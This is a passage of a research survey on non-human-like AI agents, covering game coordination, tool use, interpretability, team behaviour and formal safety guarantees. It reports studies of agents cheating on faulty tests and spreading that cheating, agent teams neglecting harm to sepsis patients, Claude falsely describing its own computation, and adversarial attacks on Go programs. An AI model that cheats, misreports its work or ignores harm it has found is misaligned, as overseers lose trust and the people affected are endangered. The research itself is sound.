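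Half of all training runs will end up on each side. Agents from two separate runs will either always pass each other or always collide, so the average score across pairs is 0.5. If 90% of people keep left, an agent that learned to keep left scores 0.9 with them, and one that learned to keep right scores 0.1. More computing power would not help, because the rules of the game do not favour either side. With ten independent choices of this kind, two runs would agree on all ten once in 1,024 times.

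In a competitive version of the same game, one player tries to collide and the other tries to pass. Either player can choose a side by tossing a coin and will then succeed half the time on average, whatever the other does, so this version has no such trap.

### Hanabi

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other hints. The researchers trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another. In one mismatch, an agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner treated that hint as a signal to play the second.

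Their remedy, other-play, shuffles the colours differently for each player during training, so that the agents cannot give any colour a private meaning. When separately trained agents played together, their average score rose to 15.32, and it reached 22.07 when the agents were also trained to predict which cards were playable.

Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the other-play agent, the players averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The sample was small and the players were not experts, but the other-play agent, which had learned without human data, did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

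Other-play requires knowing in advance which features of a game are interchangeable. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoided this requirement by training a series of agents, each of which learned to play with the one before it. Hu's team had tried a similar idea and failed, but Cui and colleagues made it work by training all the agents at the same time.

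### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two chefs in a small kitchen earn a joint score by putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook, putting it on a dish and serving it. The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained one agent with that network as its partner, and others by self-play or in a population of learning agents.

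Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation human scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. The self-play agents cooked well but followed rigid routines. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they kept trying to go round in one direction, bumping into people until the people gave up.

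People did learn to work around these habits. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is why the self-play agents did less badly with real people than with an imitation human, which could not adapt.

The team also tested a planner resembling the symbolic AI of the 1970s. It used A* search, the method from Shakey, to find a nearly optimal plan for both chefs, took the first step, and planned again after each of its partner's moves. It did very well with a copy of itself and far worse with an imitation human, apparently because it planned for a partner that moved much faster than people do. Explicit reasoning thus had the same weakness as self-play. The planner's performance recovered when the researchers gave it an exact model of its partner, but with an approximate model it got stuck in loops.

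A mistake by the other player helps a competitive agent and hurts a cooperative one. In an example from the same paper, a competitive agent chooses a move that guarantees at least 3 points and gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. A cooperative agent chooses a move that should lead to 8 points but gets 1 because its partner makes a mistake.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe but can hardly advance without temporary allies. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. An order to support another player's unit fails unless it matches that unit's order exactly. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA that was trained on this game using self-play alone.

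In a two-player variant, which is purely competitive, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% over 26 games after an adjustment for luck. In the seven-player game, equal players would average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%, but a single DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, an agent based on human games, averaged 11.0%. A single SearchBot playing with six DORAs averaged 1.1%. Even two separately trained versions of DORA scored poorly when playing with each other, at 7.5% and 3.2%.

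SearchBot and DORA each played Diplomacy well among copies of themselves, so these results don't show that only one of them understood the game. For an agent that has to work with people, though, only performance among humanlike players such as SearchBot matters.

The next year the researchers kept self-play but tied it to human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, had each simulated player maximise

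expected reward − λ × (distance from human play),

where a network trained on human games estimates how people would play, and λ sets how much the distance matters. In the simplest case, the probability of a move is proportional to h × exp(Q/λ), where h is how often people choose it and Q is its expected reward. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives B a probability of about 23%. With λ = 0.01, it gives B more than 99.9%. A high λ therefore describes a player who mostly follows custom, and a low λ one who mostly goes for the reward.

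The resulting agent, Diplodocus, modeled the other players using a range of λ values and chose its own moves using a very low one, so it anticipated human customs but did not have to follow them.

The test was a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, ranking first and third among the 43 participants, human or machine, who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is large. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

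However, 13% is close to an average result, so DORA was mediocre but not useless as an ally, even with no knowledge of human customs.

### Varied partners instead of human ones

Carroll and colleagues had also considered that practising with an imitation human might have helped their agent only because it exposed the agent to more varied situations, not because the partner behaved like a human. They thought this unlikely, but later work largely supports it.

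Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They saved each agent at the beginning, middle and end of its training, which gave them incompetent, average and expert partners. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all these partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

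In games with 114 people, this agent delivered significantly more soup than self-play agents, and more than an agent trained with an imitation human. People preferred it to every alternative. When the unskilled early versions were left out of its training partners, its average deliveries with an imitation human fell from 10.6 to 4.7. Having practised only with experts, it had not learned to work well with a hesitant partner.

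The comparison was a little unfair to human data, since the model of people was based on only a few recorded games in each kitchen. A richer model might have won. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) took the same approach further by deliberately training partners to be incompatible with one another. It reports that in one kitchen, people scored higher with the resulting agent than with an expert human partner, though only by a narrow statistical margin.

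Variety in the kitchens helps too. Kunal Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that an agent trained in many different kitchens, playing only with itself, could cooperate with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined varied kitchens with varied partners. Their agent also had to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. In games with 73 people in two kitchens where it had never trained, it outscored five other agents, including Jha's, even though most of those agents had trained in exactly those two kitchens. People also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

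Through training with other machines alone, the agent's internal activity came to reflect how skilled its partner was, and its behaviour changed accordingly. In one position, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was competent. If not, it walked to a pot where it could start at least one soup without help.

So a non-human mind can work with people. The agents that failed had trained only with partners that shared their habits, and training with varied partners corrected much of the problem without any human data. But Overcooked has few conventions to learn, and everyone agrees on the goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though it takes more steps. Strouse's method produces partners that all pursue the highest score, so an agent trained with them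 has never trained with a partner who has such a preference, and it ruins the tomato soup.

Language is the extreme case. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play agents free to invent their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English. No realistic variety of artificial training partners would include one that used English by chance. Where people's conventions are arbitrary and numerous, as in language, law or manners, an agent has to learn them from people, either from recordings beforehand or while working with them. Language-model agents, including those that work in teams, learn them from human text. An agent could learn human conventions and still solve problems in its own way, as Diplodocus did.

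### Superhuman programs with simple weaknesses

Self-play left an unexpected weakness even in Go, where it should be safest. KataGo is a free program that learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second network that was trained against a fixed copy of KataGo until it found a way to win. The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones, then captures the ring of KataGo's stones around them. KataGo responds too late to save the ring. The paper reports that the attack works even when KataGo searches up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help.

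KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the improved versions against retrained attackers. One attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developers added more positions, another attacker, using a larger ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was using much more search. The added training made the attack more difficult but did not remove the weakness.

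DORA had a similar problem. It could beat the best human players at two-player Diplomacy, but an agent trained to exploit it won about 90% of their games. The theoretical guarantee applies only to a perfect strategy, and a network that has played millions of games against itself may still be far from perfect in positions that never came up in those games.

These attackers could practise endlessly against a target that never changed, an advantage no human opponent has. A human champion might have gaps that such an attacker would find. But people handle the ring positions in Go easily, so KataGo's weakness is not just a human weakness exposed by practice. Beating champions is therefore poor evidence about where a non-human player will fail. Floyd's complaint about the parser generator applies here too, because nobody could say which positions KataGo handled correctly. Thompson's endgame table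 can't have such a gap, but only because it covers every position in a much smaller game.

### Interpretation and recognition

Some philosophers would question whether an agent that nobody could understand is possible. Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that anyone interpreting a stranger has to assume that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and reasonably consistent by the interpreter's own standards. If no such interpretation fits, he argued, we have no reason to think the creature has beliefs or is saying anything. Daniel Dennett put a similar idea in terms of prediction. We take what he called the intentional stance towards something when we predict its behaviour by asking what it would sensibly do, given certain beliefs and goals. Dennett held that if this works reliably and often, the thing really has beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it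 has them.

Dennett used a chess computer as one of his examples, and the agents in this section pass his test easily. A spectator who cannot predict AlphaGo Zero's next move can still predict that it will be a strong one. People who had never played with the Overcooked agents soon worked out where they were heading and got out of the way. These agents solve problems in unfamiliar ways, but people chose their goals, and knowing the goal is usually enough to make sense of what they do. The argument therefore does not count against non-human minds as such.

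This argument has more force against a system whose goals are also unfamiliar. Even then, a failure to interpret the system may be the interpreter's fault. If someone who didn't know the rules of Diplomacy watched a single DORA play among human-like players, many of its orders would look like blunders, because they rely on support that never comes. Among six copies of itself, the same program makes the same kind of moves and they fit together, so its competence does not depend on whether an observer can recognize it.

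Davidson's defenders can reply that someone with the rules and enough games to study could in principle interpret DORA. That is true, but if "interpretable" means interpretable by some possible interpreter with unlimited patience, the argument excludes very little. If it means interpretable by us, an objection from Thomas Nagel applies. He imagined a world in which everyone has a permanent mental age of nine, and a philosopher there who concludes that nothing exists beyond what such people could understand. The philosopher would be wrong, and there may likewise be things that we cannot understand.

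The argument thus gives us good reason to expect that we would fail to recognise some agents, but no reason to expect that they would act badly. Failing to recognise what an agent is doing would be a problem in itself for anyone who wants to use it, because people cannot correct an agent if they cannot tell what it is trying to achieve.

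## Language-model agents that use symbolic tools

The most capable general-purpose agents today are language models. For work that has to be exact, they call ordinary programs, such as calculators, databases, proof checkers and code interpreters. These agents therefore have many of the strengths described in the proposal, but a model trained on human text determines when the programs are used.

### How a model calls a program

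A language model produces only text, so to use a tool it must write a request in an agreed format, which other software detects and carries out. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a study of training methods, includes a very simple version. The model can either solve an arithmetic problem itself or write CALCULATOR followed by an expression. In the second case, the software evaluates the expression and uses the result as the answer.

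*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces reasoning with code interpreters to work published in 2023. Researchers later let models decide when to call a tool and trained them by rewarding correct results, so the models learned part of this skill by trial and error, without copying people.

An agent calls tools in a loop. Suppose someone asks for the moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks. The disks start on peg A, stacked by size with the largest at the bottom, and must end up on peg C. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and it can't be placed on a smaller disk.

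1. The model reads the request, along with its developers' description of the available tools.
2. It writes a short program. To move n disks from A to C, the program moves the top n − 1 disks to B, moves disk n to C, and then moves the other n − 1 disks from B to C. It uses the same procedure for each smaller stack.
3. The surrounding software sends the program to an interpreter, which runs it.
4. The software adds the output, a list of moves, to the text the model has already read.
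5. The model reads the longer text. It may write another program, for instance if the first one crashed. If it makes no further request, the loop ends and the model's text is the answer.

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves and seven disks take 127.

In *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote out the moves itself. Its first 22 moves were correct, but it then made an illegal move with disk 5. More illegal moves followed, and after move 63 its output stated that all the disks were on peg C. In the shortest solution, the largest disk does not move until move 64.

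An interpreter running the program above produces the same 127 legal moves every time. But it guarantees only that the program runs as written, so if the model mixes up two pegs while writing it, the interpreter will carry out that mistake just as exactly.

A language model can know a procedure and still fail to follow it reliably. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Given the complete procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the models still began to fail at about the same number of disks as they did without it. A computer from the 1970s could have followed the same procedure without a mistake. The models dated from early 2025, so their limits are weak evidence of how far current models can get.

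### The same model with and without tools

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested how much small Qwen3 models depended on running code in problems with many steps. After step 31, the researchers switched off code execution but left the record of earlier work in place. Accuracy on the next step, which had been far higher with tools, fell to between 0 and 0.4%, below the roughly 0.45% (1 in 220) expected from guessing. Further attempts did not help. Using tools increased the text the models processed by at most about 35%, and the larger model often needed less text with tools than without. Each program ran in under a second.

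*Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers trained three copies of one model on the same 1,353 school mathematics problems. One copy learned to write solutions in words, another in Python, and the third in Lean. The two copies that wrote programs stayed substantially more accurate as the number of operations grew. Python and Lean did about equally well, so the advantage seems to come from running the calculation rather than from using a language designed for proofs.

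Both experiments used small models, and the gains would probably differ for the best ones. A model also has to use a tool sensibly. In the calculator study, one model never called the calculator until the researchers rewrote its instructions. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) examines models that rely on tools too much. One remedy it describes is having the model check the tool's result against its own knowledge and independent reasoning.

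Hofstadter foresaw this arrangement in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "Perhaps not". People cannot use their neurons directly to add up a grocery bill, and he guessed that an intelligent program would have no access to the circuits behind its thinking either. It would be slowed down by treating the number 2 as a full concept with many associations. Its builders could give it a reliable, mindless pocket calculator, but the combination would still be unreliable because the intelligent part would make mistakes.

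He was wrong about speed, since a language model can add two small numbers far faster than a person. His description of the combination was very accurate, but he was too pessimistic about its value. The combination can still fail, but in these experiments it did much better than the model alone.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hofstadter also expected a thinking machine to add for much the same reasons, and in much the same way, as people do. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two calculations running in parallel:

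- One estimated the sum roughly, at somewhere near 92.
- The other found the last digit, using something like an entry in a memorised table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training.

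The researchers found that the model also used the same table entry in text that did not look like arithmetic. One example was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication. When they replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the model used the entry.

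Newell and Simon compared GPS's steps with what students said while solving problems. The same comparison would have been misleading for Claude, because its account of how it adds matched a student's but its internal steps did not. However, Anthropic warns that its method takes hours to analyse even a prompt of a few dozen words and captures only a fraction of the computation, so Claude's addition may involve more than these two routes.

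A model's account of its work can also be false. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. A tool call is easier to check because the surrounding software can record the program and its output.

### Centaur and human choices

Training on human text did not make Claude add like a person, but training directly on human behaviour might make a model's internal processing more human. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. The data covered more than ten million choices by 60,092 people.

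They then tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. In a set of economic games, it correctly predicted other people's moves 64% of the time but an artificial player's only 35% of the time, a limitation much like that of the human participants.

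Critics doubt that these results show human-like thinking:

- In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news article for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) reports tests by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. It could also give a reaction time of one millisecond.
- Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order always to choose the letter J. Centaur did not reliably comply, and still predicted people's original choices better than the specialised models. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical patterns in the responses, such as how often people repeat a choice. It did better with the original text, though, so it had not ignored the context completely.
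- Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur make its own choices between two options, one of which paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the odds swapped. People usually notice and switch, but Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all.

The last test shows why good predictions can be misleading. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their previous choice will be right most of the time, because people seldom switch, but it will never switch when it plays by itself. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play a different task by itself, and reported that it explored its options much as people do. Namazova and colleagues did not find the human pattern when they tried that task. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic objection that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the cognition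 that produces it.

Claude's arithmetic and Centaur's memory for digits are evidence that a network can match human output without copying human mechanisms. People can still object to the human habits the models reproduce.

### Which computer strengths language models have

Language models have several useful properties of computers because they are software. Developers can make as many copies of a trained model as their hardware allows, and the copies can work at the same time, as the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system did. Models also read and write much faster than people.

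They did not get exactness or repeatability in the same way. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the surrounding software usually picks one partly at random. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same request. For example, in some of Namazova's runs, Centaur kept choosing the same option, and in others it seemed to switch at random.

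Developers can reduce this variation by having the model always choose the most probable next piece of text. This makes answers more repeatable but not more correct. Changing the input without changing its meaning can still change the answer, as it did in the algebra tests described earlier. These agents still get most of their exactness from the ordinary programs they use.

### Teams that check less and copy cheats

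Copies of a model can also work as a team, and teams can have problems that a single agent does not. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, sending a patient home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

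They could not meet both goals. The test included 100 patients, so the budget was $100,000. Treating 14 patients and sending 86 home costs $99,000, and treating one more exceeds the budget. A program that met the business goal would therefore miss at least 14 of the 28 sepsis cases.

In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's capability, or its behaviour on one task, therefore did not reliably predict how its teams would behave on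 another.

To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read and label the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to discover that it harmed patients, or to try to fix the harm once they knew about it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the gap in the news task much less well. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have found in experiments that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

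Neither having agents review each other's work nor a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with the power to change any part of the program.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how cheating spreads. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They could report the fault but were forbidden to write code just to get past the test. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating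 neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

### Did imitation cause these failings?

Both studies found behaviour familiar from human groups, and the models may have learned it from human text. Vaid considers this explanation for the cheating. People break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval, and the models may have learned the same habit. In support of this, agents were much more likely to copy a cheat when the record labelled it as accepted. Adding one line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

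But the record also contained a method that passed the test after every honest attempt had failed. That method would be useful to an agent whose only goal was to pass, whether or not its teammates approved. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, which fits this explanation better than the other. Both effects probably contributed.

Learning from human text doesn't make such cheating inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 learned from human text but never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the test accepted. A program can also exploit a score without learning from human text, as EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic did.

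The hospital teams' failure also has a simpler explanation than imitation. Each coder had one part of the program to write, and developers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks. A team of STRIPS planners would also leave the whole program unchecked if none of them had the goal of checking it. But the coders could read the safety goal and sometimes noticed the harm, which gave them chances to act that such planners would not have had.

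Researchers could settle similar questions about games by training agents with and without human data. That comparison would be hard to make here, because an agent that had never learned from human text could not read the instructions, so it remains uncertain how much imitation contributed. Imitation does have a practical benefit, since people already know many ways, such as putting someone in charge of safety, to manage human-like failings.

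### Symbols as engine or interface

If learned models can do more and more of the work, it is unclear how much will remain for symbols. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that symbols will become less important for computing and more important as an interface between people and machines. Sun starts from the idea that every model of the world leaves something out, and that explicit reasoning compensates for what is missing. Early computers could hold only very simplified models, so they had to do a lot of reasoning, while richer models learned from data should need less.

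Sun gives the example of a traffic light at a busy junction. The light reduces the positions and speeds of all the vehicles to three colours, because drivers can't keep track of everything at once. Autonomous cars that follow and predict each other's movements might not need it, but pedestrians still would, because they could not inspect what the cars were computing. Regulators also could not write laws about a neural network's internal representations. People would therefore continue to state their requirements in symbols, even if the machines no longer used symbols to decide what to do. Sun accepts that machines will keep using symbols wherever that makes computation easier.

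Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, want symbols to remain part of AI systems. Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, made a case for this two years before Sun's article. Neural networks learn well from examples, but it is hard to know whether a particular answer is right. For example, if all the training photographs of rain were taken at night, a network might learn to recognise darkness instead of rain. Logic is poorly suited to learning from examples, but it makes answers easier to check.

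Platzer therefore recommends using each method where it is strong. For a self-driving vehicle, engineers could use logic to describe how it moves, train a network to control it, and then use logic again to make sure the learned controller is used safely. The safety guarantee would depend on how accurately the description fits the real vehicle.

The tool experiments are evidence against a strong version of Sun's argument. The rules of the Tower of Hanoi leave no missing information to compensate for, but something still has to work out the 127 moves, and an interpreter does that more reliably than a language model. Thompson's chess table also took hours of computation to derive from complete rules. Explicit reasoning is useful for working out the consequences of what a system already represents, as well as for filling gaps. A network can learn to anticipate some of these consequences, as AlphaZero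 did in chess, but it can also get them wrong.

Sun's argument works better for everyday knowledge, where language models have learned much of what Cyc's builders tried to write down, though a system like Cyc could still correct some of the models' errors. Symbols had both roles in the AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since the one-line statement of the theorem was an interface that mathematicians could read and argue about, and the Lean proof was for a machine to check.

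## Present-day proposals for AI that is not modelled on people

Companies now give language-model agents real work without proof of how the agents will behave. Some safety researchers want to provide that proof using the formal methods of symbolic AI. Others want powerful AI with no goals of its own, because they fear the motives a system can pick up from people. Conjecture, a London AI company, by contrast, set out to make machines reason more like people.

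### A proof for a water tank

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot show that a powerful system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, before engineers had a better theory of what would stand. Its proposal has three parts:

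- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is.
- A formal specification states in a logical language what the system must or must not do.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

Suppose a neural network controls the drain of a water tank. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100 cm. The world model consists of three assumptions:

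- The inflow adds between 0 and 6 cm of water a minute.
- When the tank is nearly full, an open drain removes between 8 and 10 cm a minute.
- The sensor's reading is within 1 cm of the true level.

The network chooses once a minute whether to open the drain, but a simple gatekeeper program opens it regardless whenever the reading is above 93. If the level starts at or below 100, a verifier can prove that it stays there:

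1. If the reading is 93 or less, the true level is at most 94. Even with the drain shut, the water rises by at most 6 cm in the next minute, which makes 100.
2. If the reading is above 93, the drain is open. It removes at least 8 cm a minute while at most 6 cm comes in, so the level falls.
3. One of these two cases applies in every minute, so the level never exceeds 100.

The proof holds whatever the network has learned, because it doesn't depend on the network. But the tank can still overflow if a branch blocks the drain, even though the proof remains valid. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that looks for signs that the model is wrong, and a backup system that can take over. Here the true level should fall by at least 2 cm in any minute when the gatekeeper has the drain open. Each reading can be off by 1 cm, so the measured level might stay the same over that minute, but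 it should never rise. If it does, one of the assumptions is false, and the backup can shut off the inflow.

Doubt about the model also adds up over time. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step lasts a minute and ε is one in a million, this lower bound is over 99.8% for a day but only about 59% for a year.

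This proposal has roots in early symbolic AI. Dalrymple and colleagues call GPS arguably the first system with separate components for modelling the world, specifying a goal and verifying a solution. They also suggest that automated planners, the line of work that includes STRIPS, could produce plans that are correct by construction. But the proposal does not depend on whether the system under control imitates people. That system could be a language model, as long as its actions pass the verifier.

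The tank is an easy case. Dalrymple and colleagues list much harder possible applications, such as household robots that never harm anyone. Specifying such a robot requires a formal definition of harm, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The researchers rank specifications on a scale from none at all to one that captures everything humans might want in every context. The tank's specification would fall somewhere in the middle, among hand-written rules for limited properties.

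### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that strong proofs are possible only for systems of symbols, and that most of the serious threats from AI involve the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that its landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

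Biology is harder still. One application in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is an AI system that verifies that a DNA sequence's risk is below a set limit. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require physically simulating several years in a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

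A commenter replied that nobody had made the proposal being criticised, since Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a much narrower goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is a good answer for known pathogens, which a machine can check against a list, but not for viruses nobody has seen before, which the more ambitious application would also have to cover.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered the general objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a model has to be true but does not have to be exact. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without anyone knowing the temperature. The tank model similarly sets limits on the inflow without predicting the weather. Martinez Suñe added that a specification can allow a small probability of harm, so the approach does not require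 a failure rate of zero.

Limits that are both true and useful are hard to find. If the tank's owner allows for storms by raising the maximum inflow from 6 to 9 cm a minute, the drain may not keep up, and the verifier can no longer prove that the tank won't overflow. In a comment on Ammann's reply, a critic called "risible" the idea that people could build models that are certain to be true and still tight enough to be useful. Another commenter asked what such a model of human psychology would look like. Nobody has built one, and it would be needed to prove that a chatbot will not manipulate its users.

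In the discussion of Dickson's article, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, argued instead that nobody has to verify arbitrary machines, because engineers can design machines so that proofs about them are possible. He also thinks physicists already know all the laws that govern everyday life. Other commenters disputed how much that helps, since engineers rarely derive the behaviour of materials from fundamental physics and mostly rely on measurements.

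One objection in that discussion applies even to pure software. A program might meet its specification perfectly and still send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. Ruling this out would require a model of every system the program might contact. Proofs are therefore much better at protecting a system from attackers than at preventing it from harming others, which is the protection people need from a powerful agent.

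Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles are fundamental as well as practical, and reports that even simplified versions of a system's task of verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. But solvers routinely handle large industrial cases of satisfiability, which is also NP-complete, so this result is a weaker objection than the lack of good models.

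### Safeguarded AI moves to software

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, backed the approach with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. In early 2024, ARIA planned to build a gatekeeper for powerful AI, much like the tank's but far more general, and to show that it worked in important industries. Success was intended to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through such gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on applications by April 2025.

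That November, Dalrymple cancelled an £18 million strand that would have paid one organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading models were improving faster than he had expected, and that many of the abilities he wanted to pay for would therefore soon exist anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, and Ammann took over as director.

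Ammann gives a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis for the programme: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient through an open-source toolkit that lets fleets of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. People would focus on checking the specifications and assumptions.

In October 2026 ARIA was still building and testing that toolkit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. One of the older teams had interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business, built mathematical models of supply chains, and started testing tools with companies. Another call for proposals, open on a rolling basis, offers teams eight-week cycles of work, after which a separate partner attacks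 each verified system. The programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA moved its main effort to software, where Dickson thought formal verification was already useful, though it did not say that he was right about the physical world. The tools for verifying software have improved greatly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help as much with modelling the world. Verifying compiled code hardly tests that doubt, because a computer already holds the code in full.

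### Bengio's Scientist AI

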